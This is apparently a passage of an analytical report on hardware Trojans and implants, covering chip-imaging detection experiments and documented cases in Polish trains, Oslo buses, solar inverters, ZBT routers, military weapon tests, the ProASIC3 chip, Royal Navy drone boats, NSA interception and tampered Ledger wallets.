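Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) describes the best detection experiment on real chips, by researchers at the university and a neighbouring Max Planck institute. They compared four chips, made in successively finer technologies from 90 down to 28 nanometres, with their design files. Because they could not alter finished chips, one of them altered the design files instead. The others then had to find 40 small differences without knowing what or where they were.

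The researchers ground and etched the chips down to the lowest layers, took several thousand electron-microscope images, and used software to compare the images with the plans cell by cell. The software found 37 of the 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells.

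That left open whether a cleaner room and a better microscope would solve the problem. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images with a method that compares the positions of the tiny vertical connections in each cell. They applied it to the 24 changes in which one working cell had replaced another.

| Chip | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
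|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method missed nothing, which is an improvement for the finest chip. It did badly on the 65-nanometre images, where it mistook bright blemishes for connections, and the researchers suggest using both methods together. Once the images existed, analysing the 28-nanometre chip took only about a day on a laptop and a few hours of an analyst's time.

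Both sets of results overstate how well a defender would do, however, because the 2023 team picked its replacement cells more or less at random. An attacker who knew the library would pick a cell that looks the same as the original but does something else. Dorschel and colleagues searched for such pairs and found very close matches in all four libraries, mostly between cells that give opposite outputs. In the 28-nanometre library, five pairs looked identical with their method. Sharper images of the same kind would not tell those cells apart, but a more expensive technique that shows how the silicon was treated might.

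To show what this allows, they swapped two cells in a 28-nanometre processor design and three in a 65-nanometre one. Both processors then gave every program full privileges, much as the chip that Yang and colleagues built did, but without any added gates. They completed and simulated the layouts but did not manufacture them. The swap has no trigger, so it is always active and would be discovered as soon as a program got access that the processor should have refused. Hiding it behind a trigger would take many more swaps.

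A chip's designer can defend against this attack by avoiding the nine kinds of cell that have an identical twin in the 28-nanometre library, so that an attacker has no lookalike to swap in. In the researchers' test, this made the chip 0.013 percent larger and had a similarly small effect on speed and power.

Checking a design before manufacture has so far worked less well than dissecting the finished chip, though it would be more convenient. In *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026) trained software to pick out Trojan gates in standard test circuits. Their best classifier caught 69 percent of them, and 48 percent of its alarms were correct. It raised 4.74 false alarms per 1,000 gates, about 14 times the rate of the 2023 imaging experiment. The comparison is a little unfair, since the classifier had no clean design to check against.

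Designers have also tried to leave no room on a chip for an attacker to insert a Trojan. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers hardened layouts for a modern 7-nanometre process against three attackers. Even the best layouts still had some weakness that the attackers could exploit.

The imaging results have two large limits for a military buyer. The first is that inspection destroys the chip, so the buyer can check a sample but never the part that goes into the weapon. Checking a sample is enough to detect an attacker who tampered with every chip in a batch, but not one who swapped a single repair part.

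The second is that the inspector needs a design they can trust. Yang and colleagues thought an electron microscope would be little use against their Trojan because the added gate looks like all the others, but an inspector with the original layout might still notice a gate where the plan shows empty space. King and colleagues changed the design itself, adding 68 lines of code for one mechanism and 117 for the other to a description of about 11,200 lines. Their implant is the most capable interactive one in this research, but a factory that built the design faithfully would produce a chip that matches its plans. The Bochum method, though the best for inspection, was not meant to find changes in the design and would pass the chip.

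Yang and colleagues concluded that the best hope was to monitor a chip's behaviour while it runs. Swarup Bhunia, one of HAMLOCK's designers, told Help Net Security that monitoring could also be very effective for AI systems, alongside checks of the silicon. In a weapon, monitoring would help more against interactive implants than against one-shot ones. An interactive implant has to keep doing things the host's designers never intended, and each of them is another chance to detect it. A monitor that detects a one-shot implant going off may have only milliseconds before the host is lost.

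## What inspectors found in trains, buses, inverters and routers

Researchers planted the hidden functions in those laboratory chips themselves, so the experiments are not evidence that anyone does the same to equipment in everyday use. Civilian machines provide better evidence because their owners can take them apart and publish what they find, which armed forces rarely do. Since 2022, inspectors have reported on Polish trains, electric buses in Oslo, solar inverters and internet routers. In each case, suspicion fell mainly on the product's manufacturer, not on an outsider who had tampered with it. The inspectors found what look like implants in the trains and routers, but nothing that clearly counts as one in the buses or inverters.

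### Trains that would not start

In spring 2022 a Polish repair company, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), finished overhauling an electric train and could not get it to move. It was one of eleven Impuls trains that Lower Silesian Railways had bought from the manufacturer Newag. Newag had also bid for the overhaul, at about $750,000 more than SPS. According to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), SPS had followed the maker's 20,000 pages of instructions, and the train's computer showed that it was ready to run, but no voltage reached the motors. A second train failed in the same way. When SPS coupled a working train to a disabled one to tow it, the working train stopped too, and by late 2023 nobody had established why. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, though the instructions did not mention one.

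SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers. They copied the memory of several on-board computers and compared trains that ran with trains that did not. Some stored values differed, and changing them got a train moving. The railway was about to cancel the contract, and its representatives were due to arrive 48 minutes later.

Finding out why the trains had stopped took months longer. The researchers eventually examined the software of 29 trains from several operators and found undocumented functions in all but five. Different trains had different conditions for locking:

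- spending at least ten days at one of several named repair workshops, which the software identified by satellite position;
- standing idle for 21 days;
- having a part replaced, which the software detected from the serial number;
- reaching a million kilometres;
- a calendar date.

These locks only kept the train from running, so they belong at the bottom of the scale of control, with the fixed dates and conditions.

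The date lock also shows how a fixed plan can go wrong. One train was due for servicing in November 2021. Its software would report a false compressor failure if the day was the 21st or later, the month was November or later, and the year was 2021 or later. But the train went into the workshop early and came out in January 2022, when the month no longer met the condition. The false failure appeared on 21 November 2022, a year late, when the train was not in a workshop. Because the software checked the day and month separately, the lock released on 1 December and returned on 21 December. Woźniak, in *Newag admits*, describes the train as locking itself twice a year, which comes to 21 days a year.

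The date lock stayed in place even after the researchers found it. They could unlock most of the trains by changing stored settings, but removing the date lock meant changing the software, and the train would then have needed a new certificate before it could legally run. An air force that found an implant in a certified aircraft might also have to choose between flying with it and grounding the aircraft until someone approved clean software.

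Some of the findings go slightly beyond a fixed effect. The researchers discovered that pressing buttons in the cab in a certain sequence would undo one of the locks. After the press reported that SPS had got a train running, the trains received a software update that removed this option. Whoever issued the update could therefore still change how the locks worked, but only when the trains received new software. One train also contained a device connected to a mobile-phone modem, and the on-board computer sent it the status of the lock. BadCyber presumes that the device allowed remote communication. The researchers found a way for the train to send reports but did not describe it receiving commands.

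Newag denies that it installed any locks. In *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is Polish rail safe?", 2025), the company argues that it had no motive, because maintenance is only about 5 percent of its business and breakdowns damage the reputation for reliability that helps it sell new trains. It accuses SPS and Dragon Sector of breaching its copyright and endangering passengers by interfering with the control system.

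Newag had earlier suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software. But Woźniak found that Newag says in its copyright suit that Dragon Sector installed no modified software. By Newag's own account, then, the three researchers did not add the locks, though somebody else might have. Newag's denial is also hard to reconcile with the screens in the driver's cab, which run on a separate system. They apparently showed a copyright warning when a train moved after more than 21 idle days, the same period that triggered the lock. Newag mentions these warnings in its own paper, but its spokesman told Woźniak that the company did not know what caused them.

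Experts on both sides have a stake in the dispute. SPS competes with Newag for repair work. wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki* reports that a software audit found no locking mechanisms, but Newag commissioned that audit. Poland's national computer emergency team had no such stake, and Woźniak reports that it considered Dragon Sector's conclusions trustworthy. There is therefore strong evidence that the locks existed, but weaker evidence about who ordered them and why.

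The courts had not settled the matter by spring 2026. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) describes two suits by Newag against SPS and members of Dragon Sector. Newag wants more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw for breach of copyright and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, mainly for damage to its reputation. Poland's competition office has opened an inquiry into the company's practices. In May 2026 Newag was asking parliament to lift the immunity of an MP, Paulina Matysiak, so that it could take her to court over her statements about the trains. Do Rzeczy's *Polska firma chce odebrania immunitetu poseł Matysiak* reported that month, citing the company, that a criminal investigation into the breakdowns was still open and that none of Newag's employees faced charges.

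### Two buses inside a mountain

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region, took two electric buses inside a mountain in 2025 to cut them off from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch firm VDL. Ruter wanted to know whether the buses could spy on people and whether anyone could interfere with them remotely, according to its *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*.

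The cameras were not connected to the internet, so Ruter concluded that they could not send pictures to anyone. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air, but the Yutong could. Its maker could use a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card to access the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter did not say that it had seen anyone do so, although some headlines reported that the tests had shown the maker could switch buses off.

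The maker's remote access to the buses exists for updates and diagnostics, and Ruter reported no hidden code for stopping the bus, so the access isn't clearly an implant. But the maker could use the same connection to stop the buses without hiding anything in them.

The bus has a wide command channel, since an update can contain any instructions, but its authority is narrow because this connection leads to the battery and power supply, not the steering. The bus therefore resembles the drone with an implant in its power converter, except that it also has a mobile connection. According to the Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025), Ruter said that nobody could operate the buses remotely. Movia, a Danish transport company, said that advisers from the University of South-Eastern Norway had concluded that neither hackers nor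 the supplier could do so.

Ruter tested only one of its more than 100 Yutong buses. For this finding, one bus is reasonable evidence about others of the same model, because the update connection is part of the design.

The bus was simple to defend because its systems are not closely integrated and only one connection links its critical functions to the outside world. Ruter can block that connection, or delay incoming signals so that its staff can inspect an update before it reaches the bus.

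Ruter expects this to get harder. It compares today's buses to a car from 2016 and says the risk will grow as buses gain driver-support systems and autonomy. Automatic braking needs a computer that can apply the brakes, and lane-keeping needs one that can turn the wheels. Anyone who can change the software on those computers may be able to do more than cut the power. With full autonomy, the computer also chooses the route, and there may be no driver on board to take over. Ruter also expects the next generation of buses to be more integrated, so guarding one connection may no longer be enough. It wants security requirements in place before those buses arrive.

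In a reply that the Associated Press quoted from the Guardian, Yutong said it "strictly complies" with local laws. It said it stores the data in Germany, encrypts them and uses them only to maintain and improve the vehicles. This addresses privacy, but not whether the company could stop a bus. Movia added that the Norwegian advisers considered this a problem with all vehicles that have such electronics, not just Chinese ones.

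### Undocumented radios in solar inverters

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current the grid uses. In May 2025 Reuters reported that US energy officials were reassessing the risk from Chinese-made inverters because some contained communication devices not listed in their documentation. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources and did not give the number of inverters examined. One source said similar devices had turned up in batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

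The US Department of Energy then had its national laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* reports two cases in which the communications differed from the official documents. The department judged both differences non-malicious and unintentional. Documentation often lists only the communication features that the maker has switched on, so an unlisted radio may be one that the maker has not switched on.

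Even a deliberately hidden radio would only be a possible command channel, and neither the laboratories nor Reuters' sources, as pv magazine reports them, described a payload. The inverters therefore cannot be placed on the scale from fixed effect to free tasking.

Thirty clean inverters are good evidence against common implants and poor evidence against rare ones. Suppose that the laboratories chose their inverters at random and would have noticed any implant. If 10 percent of all inverters contained one, the chance of finding none in 30 would be

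0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.04.

If only 1 percent did, the chance would be

0.99<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.74.

So the inspection would probably have missed the implants if one inverter in a hundred had them. The department's figure covers only inverters, so it is not evidence for or against what Reuters' source said about batteries.

The department considered a single compromised inverter unlikely to affect the whole power grid. Coordinated manipulation at many sites could do more but would be harder. An attacker would therefore need implants in many inverters, which would give inspectors more chances to find one. In a very large fleet, though, even 1 percent of the inverters may be a large number.

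### Routers that take any order

The clearest example of an interactive implant in ordinary use comes from routers made by Shenzhen Zhibotong Electronics (ZBT), a Chinese company whose products other firms often resell under their own names. The security company VulnCheck bought one of the routers and examined its firmware. *ENDLESSDOORS Is Phoning Home. Pick Up* (Baines, August 2026) reports that the firmware contained a program disguised as a normal part of the operating system. The program started whenever the router did, contacted a server on the internet, and ran any command it received with full administrator privileges.

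VulnCheck named the implant ENDLESSDOORS. To test it, the researchers posed as the server on an isolated network and gained complete control of their router. They found the same implant in firmware for 20 models on the manufacturer's download page. Gridinsoft's *ENDLESSDOORS Backdoor in Zbtlink Routers* cites VulnCheck's estimate that at least 100,000 affected routers are in use, but notes that the figure measures possible exposure, not the number of victims.

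The team then paid $88 for a router that a small New York company sold on Amazon as its own brand. It was a ZBT product with firmware from 2019, too old to contain ENDLESSDOORS. Baines, in *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain*, describes two other implants that the researchers found inside it:

- DARKLANTERN waits for commands from the internet. In four days of scanning that August, VulnCheck found 203 exposed devices in 22 countries, which identified themselves as 16 different models.
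- SPEAKINGSTONE contacts a server and waits for instructions, as ENDLESSDOORS does. Its operator can run any command, take the owner's login details for the internet provider, send the owner's web traffic to a different destination, or open a connection for logging in directly.

All three implants let their operators assign them any task. Firewalls usually block uninvited connections from outside but let the devices behind them connect to the internet. Two of the implants make outgoing connections, so they can receive commands even on a router behind several firewalls, provided the router can reach the server. DARKLANTERN relies on incoming connections, so an ordinary firewall can cut it off.

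None of the three can reliably distinguish its operator's orders from anyone else's, and VulnCheck exploited this weakness in SPEAKINGSTONE. Routers with no main server configured tried to reach a backup address that nobody owned, so VulnCheck registered it. By 21 August, 392 devices had contacted the address, each reporting its model, software version and other details.

Of those 392 devices, 390 were in China, and 363 were the same model, which a Chinese mobile carrier appears to have supplied to its customers. Baines concludes that this was domestic surveillance technology. It may well have been, but a carrier that managed its customers' routers remotely would produce the same geographical pattern. VulnCheck's reports describe what the implants can do, but they don't document any orders that ZBT or a government sent to them.

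ZBT called ENDLESSDOORS an "after-sales technical support tool", used only when a customer asks for help, and said that nobody had ever used it for unauthorised access. Baines replies that the researchers found no way for a customer to request or authorise a session, and that ZBT cannot know who has used the implants, since strangers can take them over. It is also hard to explain why the tool was disguised as part of the operating system, since a support tool has no need for that.

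ZBT's hardware does not always contain the implants. The Canadian company MoFi writes its own firmware for routers based on a ZBT design, and the version that VulnCheck examined was clean. Replacing the firmware may therefore remove an implant in the original, though Baines recommends replacing the whole device for the affected routers.

### How far this applies to weapons

| Equipment | Who looked, and at what | What they found | What it lets someone do |
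|---|---|---|---|
| Newag trains | Dragon Sector, hired by a rival repair firm; 29 trains | Undocumented functions in 24 | Stop the train, under conditions fixed in advance |
| Yutong buses | Ruter, the operator; one bus | The maker's access to battery and power control | In theory, stop the bus at a chosen time |
| Inverters | US national laboratories; about 30 units | Two undocumented differences, judged non-malicious | Nothing shown |
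| ZBT routers | VulnCheck; two routers and firmware for 20 models | Three implants | Run any command on the router |

Only the routers gave anyone full remote control. A router is a networked computer with no wheels or motors, so whoever controls its software controls everything it does. This fits the laboratory results, where the one prototype that accepted new commands remotely was also in a networked computer. A bus has a network connection too, but the part Yutong can reach does not control the steering.

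The train locks are weaker evidence that remote command is difficult, because whoever wrote them may never have wanted to control the trains remotely. If the purpose was to win repair contracts, as the researchers' findings suggest, the locks only needed to stop the trains.

These results apply best to military equipment that resembles civilian equipment. An army that buys commercial routers or trucks gets the same update connections and possibly the same implants. A drone with a general-purpose computer and a data link resembles a router in many ways, but none of these inspections tested whether an attacker could learn enough about a drone's flight software to fly it.

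Routers are online almost all the time, but an implant like ENDLESSDOORS would rarely be able to reach its server from a weapon that is in storage or being jammed. The train locks, however, would work as well in a stored missile as in a train.

The makers, or someone with similar access, could put these functions into the product before delivery. The cases are therefore a fair guide to what a weapon's manufacturer or one of its suppliers could do, but not to what an enemy could do without access to the factory or the repair chain.

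These cases are a poor basis for estimating how common implants are in weapons. The train locks were discovered because trains broke down in peacetime and a repair firm was losing more than $1,000 a day on each one. An implant that stayed inactive until a war would give no such warning. The routers kept working normally, and VulnCheck found no earlier public description of DARKLANTERN, although the firmware in its own router was seven years old. Inspectors are also more likely to find careless work, and an intelligence service would probably hide an implant better than ZBT did.

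## What tests of military equipment have shown

Armed forces also test their own equipment, but they mostly look for weak software rather than implants, and they publish little of what they find. The fullest public account is still GAO's 2018 review, which covers tests that Pentagon teams ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons in the later stages of development. It therefore describes an earlier generation of defences.

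### Control within a day

Nearly all the major weapons that the Pentagon tested in those years had weaknesses serious enough to threaten their missions. In one case, two testers got into a weapon's computers within an hour and gained full control of the system within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, which let it see their screens, disrupt the system and watch how they reacted. A third team displayed a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

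Attackers usually begin by scanning a system, which means sending it routine queries to learn what is running on it. In some tests, the scan alone shut down parts of the weapon, and one team had to stop for safety reasons.

GAO does not define "full control," but it describes testers who got into one part of a system, moved through the rest and gave themselves increasing privileges. That amounts to control of the weapon's computers. It could include the power to steer or fire, since GAO lists flying aircraft and targeting missiles among the tasks that software performs. GAO withheld the weapons' names and many details for security reasons, and its published results don't include a test team flying an aircraft or launching a missile against the operators' wishes.

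It is also partly unclear how much help the testers had, because GAO did not report what access the two-person team started with. The Pentagon distinguishes insiders, who have a password and physical access, from "near-siders", such as visitors touring a ship, who can touch the equipment but are not authorized to use it. Remote users have neither a password nor physical access. One weapon's security kept out remote users but not insiders or near-siders.

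Officials from one weapons programme complained that testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that this help made up for testers having less time and money than a real enemy. One team had only 41 hours with its weapon, and others were not allowed to attack the contractor's network or enter through classified networks. The reply is convincing for a state-backed attacker, so the results are decent evidence of what a well-prepared attacker could do, but weaker evidence of how easily an outsider could get in.

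These tests are not evidence about implants. The testers got in through poor passwords, unencrypted messages and unfixed faults. One weapon programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment. Counterfeit parts were outside the scope of the tests, and GAO did not examine microelectronics in depth, so a weapon could have passed every test with a hardware Trojan inside it.

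The tests suggest what an implant might achieve once in place. It would already be past many of the defences that the testers had to defeat, and it could perhaps spread across the weapon's internal network as they did.

Operators were also bad at noticing intruders. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed while making no effort to hide. When a team rebooted a weapon to take it out of action, the operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. One warning system was always red, so people ignored it. Monitoring may in principle be a good defence against interactive implants, but only if operators pay attention to the alarms.

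Testers stopped parts of weapons by accident but never took control of one that way, which fits the view that control is harder. Still, a day is a short time to take control, so once an attacker is inside a weapon that is essentially a network of computers, controlling it may be only modestly harder than stopping it.

### Testing since 2018

Later reports cover the limits of testing more than new break-ins. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported for fiscal year 2022 that shortages of staff and money still limited its ability to test against teams imitating a hostile state. The next year, it reported that relatively simple cyberattacks using radio signals had caused "critical mission disruptions", but it did not describe the attackers as gaining control. Keeping a weapon off the internet would not have stopped such attacks.

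Testers have also lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against cyber and electronic attack, according to a DOT&E finding reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025). DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) again called for investment to close gaps in testing, and urged testers to find cyber weaknesses early, when they are cheaper to fix. DOT&E did not have enough test data to judge how well even the systems US Cyber Command uses for its own operations would withstand cyberattack.

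In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff, and it lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some of the remaining staff now cover more weapons, or kinds of weapon they know little about. GAO (2026) concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. POGO, a Washington watchdog group, counted 152 programmes under the office's oversight after the cuts, down 39 percent from 251. A lack of reported problems since 2025 is therefore less reassuring than it would have been before the cuts.

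### The hidden function in the ProASIC3

Researchers outside government have found a hidden function in a chip that armed forces use. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, examined the ProASIC3, a field-programmable chip from Actel, by then part of Microsemi. Its maker sold it as highly secure and told customers that nobody could copy their designs by reading them back out of the chip.

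The researchers found a function in the chip's test circuitry that let anyone with a secret key read the design. They recovered the key by measuring tiny variations in the chip's operation, which they said takes hours. By their account, an attacker with this access could copy the design, change the chip's security keys, load a new design containing a Trojan, or permanently damage the chip. No update can remove the function, because it is part of the silicon.

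Skorobogatov and Woods called the undocumented command in the chip a deliberately inserted backdoor. Sceptics replied that it was a debugging feature. Chip makers do need ways to examine faulty chips, and a careful maker might well protect such a feature with a key. Skorobogatov and Woods had anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that undocumented test commands are common and did not count several others in the same chip as backdoors. They counted a command as a backdoor only if it gave access to the customer's design when that was supposed to be impossible.

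Meeting that criterion means that the function broke a security promise, but it doesn't establish why someone put it there, since a forgotten factory tool and a spy's backdoor could both meet it. The researchers also acknowledged that an outside analyst would not know who added such a feature or at what stage. The ProASIC3 function is an implant in the broad sense because users did not know about it. It is not a confirmed hardware Trojan, because nobody has shown that it was a malicious change.

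Whatever its origin, using it requires access to the chip's test port. Skorobogatov and Woods had the chip in a socket on their own test board. In a weapon, an attacker would normally have to open the equipment, perhaps during maintenance, or find a host that connects the port to something reachable from outside. Skorobogatov and Woods suggested that a malicious program carrying the key could search a network for these chips and reprogram them remotely, and noted that the maker advertised remote updates over the internet. The worry is reasonable for equipment wired for such updates, but they presented the attack as a possibility, not as something they had done.

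The researchers also extracted a complete design in a week without the hidden function, using a different weakness and 50 sample chips. An attacker with physical access to the chip has other ways to attack it, so the hidden function matters most if someone can reach it remotely.

### Cameras on the Royal Navy's drone boats

In August 2026 The Telegraph reported that cameras on British military drone boats had been sending signals to an internet address in China. The boats are K3 Scouts from the British company Kraken, each about 8.4 metres long. The Ministry of Defence ordered 20 of them in March 2026, according to Naval Technology's *UK MoD plays down leak fears over China-linked K3 USV cameras* (2026).

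The ministry confirmed to TWZ, for *Chinese Components In Royal Navy's New Drone Boat Raise Cyber Security Concerns*, that a routine check had identified "an issue" in one of the boat's sub-systems. It said a thorough investigation had found no evidence of anyone accessing, compromising or transmitting its data. Kraken acknowledged that some cameras from another supplier contained a few foreign components. The statements that TWZ and Naval Technology quote don't mention China. That detail comes from The Telegraph, which relied on an unnamed defence source.

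The reported signals were "heartbeats", short automatic messages showing that a device is on and working. Business Standard's *UK Navy finds Chinese parts in unmanned vessels, officials deny data breach* notes that such messages may also reveal a device's location. Revealing the boats' location would matter because British special forces were about to take them to the Persian Gulf, according to The Telegraph. Any signal to China seems to contradict the ministry's statement that nobody had transmitted its data, but TWZ suggests that the ministry may not count a heartbeat as data of military value.

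Many commercial cameras contact a server automatically, so a heartbeat alone is weak evidence of an implant. Nobody has published evidence that the cameras received instructions or that someone deliberately hid the function. Alicia Kearns, an opposition spokeswoman on security, said the cameras had recorded special forces' faces and training, with data flowing to China. Her claim goes well beyond the heartbeats The Telegraph described.

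The connection could still have served as a command channel, as outgoing connections do for two of the implants in ZBT's routers. An attacker's power over the boat would depend on what the cameras can affect. Kraken had earlier told TWZ that the K3 has four cameras for viewing its surroundings and a separate mount for longer-range sensors. An implant in one of those four cameras might blind or mislead someone steering the boat remotely, but there is no public evidence that an attacker could reach the engine or rudder through the cameras.

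According to The Telegraph, the ministry removed the cameras' internet access after the discovery. The ministry would neither confirm nor deny this.

The affair is better evidence about purchasing than about implants. The supplier had assured the buyers that the component was secure, and Kraken described the cameras as complying with US defence law, which bars parts from certain manufacturers. A camera can comply and still contain Chinese parts from companies the law does not bar. The navy learned of the problem by testing the equipment.

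### A ban on three chip makers

The US government proposes to extend the approach of barring particular manufacturers. FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), a draft rule published on 17 February 2026 by the agencies that write federal purchasing regulations, would carry out a law that Congress passed for fiscal year 2023. From 23 December 2027, the rule would bar federal agencies from buying electronics containing chips from three Chinese companies, which Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026) identifies as SMIC, CXMT and YMTC.

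For critical systems, the ban would also cover products that use other products containing such chips. For example, an agency might be unable to buy a drone's ground control station if the drone contained such a chip.

The FAR Council gives hidden functions as a main reason for the purchasing ban. It warns that adversaries have many opportunities to add hardware backdoors, malicious firmware and malicious software to a chip during production, and that these are far harder to find and deal with once the chip is inside a finished product. It does not distinguish implants that disable equipment from those that accept commands, and a purchasing ban does not require that distinction.

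Sellers would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into where their chips come from and certify the result. They could rely on suppliers' certifications and websites, and would have 72 hours to report a banned chip they discovered after winning a contract. The council estimates the total cost at about $1.9 billion over ten years.

The rule would do little for weapons already in service. Agencies would not have to remove banned chips from existing equipment, and they could keep using them in spare parts for as long as that equipment lasts. This exception is understandable, since many old weapons would otherwise be impossible to repair, but the Defense Science Board thought it had seen possible attempts at sabotage in replacement parts. The ban also depends on who made a chip, so it would not protect against someone tampering with a design before an approved factory makes it.

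### Whether anyone has confirmed a Trojan in a weapon

None of the best-known suspected cases has been publicly confirmed as a hardware Trojan in a fielded weapon. The story about Syria's radar, the Defense Science Board's suspicious parts and the instances that Cohen mentioned to Congress all remain unconfirmed. The ProASIC3's hidden function is real, but its purpose is disputed. The Royal Navy's cameras sent signals, but nobody has reported finding a malicious circuit in them. When the FAR Council explained the risk and the benefits of its rule, it described opportunities for attack and cited no confirmed case, although one would have strengthened its argument. A lesser-known confirmed case may exist, but the public argument does not depend on one.

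The lack of public reports of Trojans in weapons would be stronger evidence of their absence if armed forces looked harder and published what they found. The tests that GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts, and the imaging that finds altered circuits destroys the chip. A military that found a Trojan would also have good reasons to keep it secret, such as studying the implant, hiding how it was found, or not revealing to the enemy which weapons still had it.

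Officials also withhold information that is much more ordinary. In *China*, a written answer to Parliament about Chinese-made drones, the British defence minister Luke Pollard (2025) declined to give details because they could help adversaries. In December 2025 he acknowledged a risk from Chinese components in military technology but cited no cases. On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon's testing office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, which the Pentagon explained by citing operational security. According to POGO, which published its own copies, the files were still online in mid-August for anyone who knew the addresses.

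A rough calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose a weapon contains a Trojan, the military has a 20 percent chance of finding it, and there is a 20 percent chance that it would then tell the public. The chance that the public hears nothing is

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96.

Someone who started out thinking a Trojan as likely as not should therefore lower that estimate only to

0.96 / (0.96 + 1) ≈ 49 percent.

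If the chance of discovery were 50 percent and the chance of publication 90 percent, as they might be for a civilian machine with an angry owner, silence would lower the estimate to about 35 percent. These figures are invented, but silence lowers the estimate very little whenever the chances of discovery and publication are small. Secrecy is not evidence that Trojans exist either, because a military that had found none would also refuse to discuss its weapons' weaknesses.

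The lack of public reports is better evidence against Trojans being common than against any existing. If 50 types of weapon each contained a Trojan, and each Trojan had a 4 percent chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be 0.96<sup>50</sup>, or about 13 percent. This assumes the chances are independent, which they probably aren't, since a few governments decide what to publish about most of the world's advanced weapons.

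## Cases in which the attacker kept a working link

Nobody has publicly confirmed a hardware Trojan in a fielded weapon, but attackers have put implants into other equipment and later received reports from them. The best-known examples are a US intelligence agency's interception of network equipment and a series of thefts from cryptocurrency wallets in autumn 2026. These attackers apparently had no access to the manufacturer, unlike whoever put the hidden functions into the Polish trains and the ZBT routers. They got hold of genuine products that had already left the factory, as an enemy might do with a weapon's spare parts.

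### Network equipment intercepted in shipment

A unit chief at the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications for the United States, wrote *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* for an internal newsletter in June 2010. According to the article, the agency and its partners intercepted servers and routers on their way to surveillance targets and took them to a secret location. Staff installed "beacon implants", repacked the devices and sent them on. The unit chief counted these operations among the most productive of the agency's hacking division because they put access points inside networks that were otherwise hard to enter. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked the article, which became public in May 2014.

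A longer version of the newsletter describes a beacon that contacted a covert NSA server several months after staff had installed it. The agency knew that the device containing it was going to Syria's state telecommunications company for use in the country's internet backbone. It used the beacon to break further into the device and survey the surrounding network, and discovered that a Syrian mobile phone network used the same backbone. The NSA had never got into that mobile network before, but it was soon collecting call records automatically, including who had called whom and where they were. It also reached the records of other mobile networks in the region and a switch that carried the calls themselves.

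This operation was fully interactive, because the NSA did something that nobody had planned when staff installed the beacon. But the beacon itself may have done very little. The newsletter reports only that it called back and gave the agency access, and staff could then do the rest with other tools. The shadow mode that King and colleagues built works in a similar way.

The newsletter is fairly good evidence because the agency wrote it for its own staff. However, a unit chief describing the unit's work would naturally pick a success. The newsletter doesn't say whether the beacons were hardware or firmware. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations*, a response to reports that the NSA had tampered with the company's routers, notes that the published document gives no information about specific Cisco products or implant techniques.

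The newsletter also doesn't explain why the beacon took months to make contact. One likely reason is that an implant in a router can't send a signal until somebody installs the router and connects it. Such a delay hardly matters for spying, but it would be a serious problem for an attacker who needed to control a weapon on the first day of a war.

### Wallets that sent out their owners' secrets

A hardware wallet is a small device that keeps the keys to its owner's cryptocurrency off the internet. During setup it displays a recovery phrase, often 24 words long. Anyone who has the phrase can rebuild the wallet on another device and spend the money.

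On 9 October 2026 people in Southeast Asia who had bought cryptocurrency wallets made by the French company Ledger began reporting that their money was gone. The thieves had acquired genuine wallets, added hardware and put them back into resellers' stock, Ledger said in The Block's *Ledger expands hardware hack investigation to Germany, UAE as new cases emerge* (2026). The implant captured the recovery phrase during setup and sent it over the mobile phone network, according to The Block's *Ledger confirms hardware implant in CryptoBilis reseller units* (2026). It did not change the wallet's security chip, its operating system or the owner's transactions.

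Mark Karpelès, the former head of the Mt. Gox cryptocurrency exchange, says he bought one of the tampered wallets in Malaysia. According to Help Net Security's *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (2026), it arrived in intact shrink wrap and passed Ledger's authenticity check because the security chip was real.

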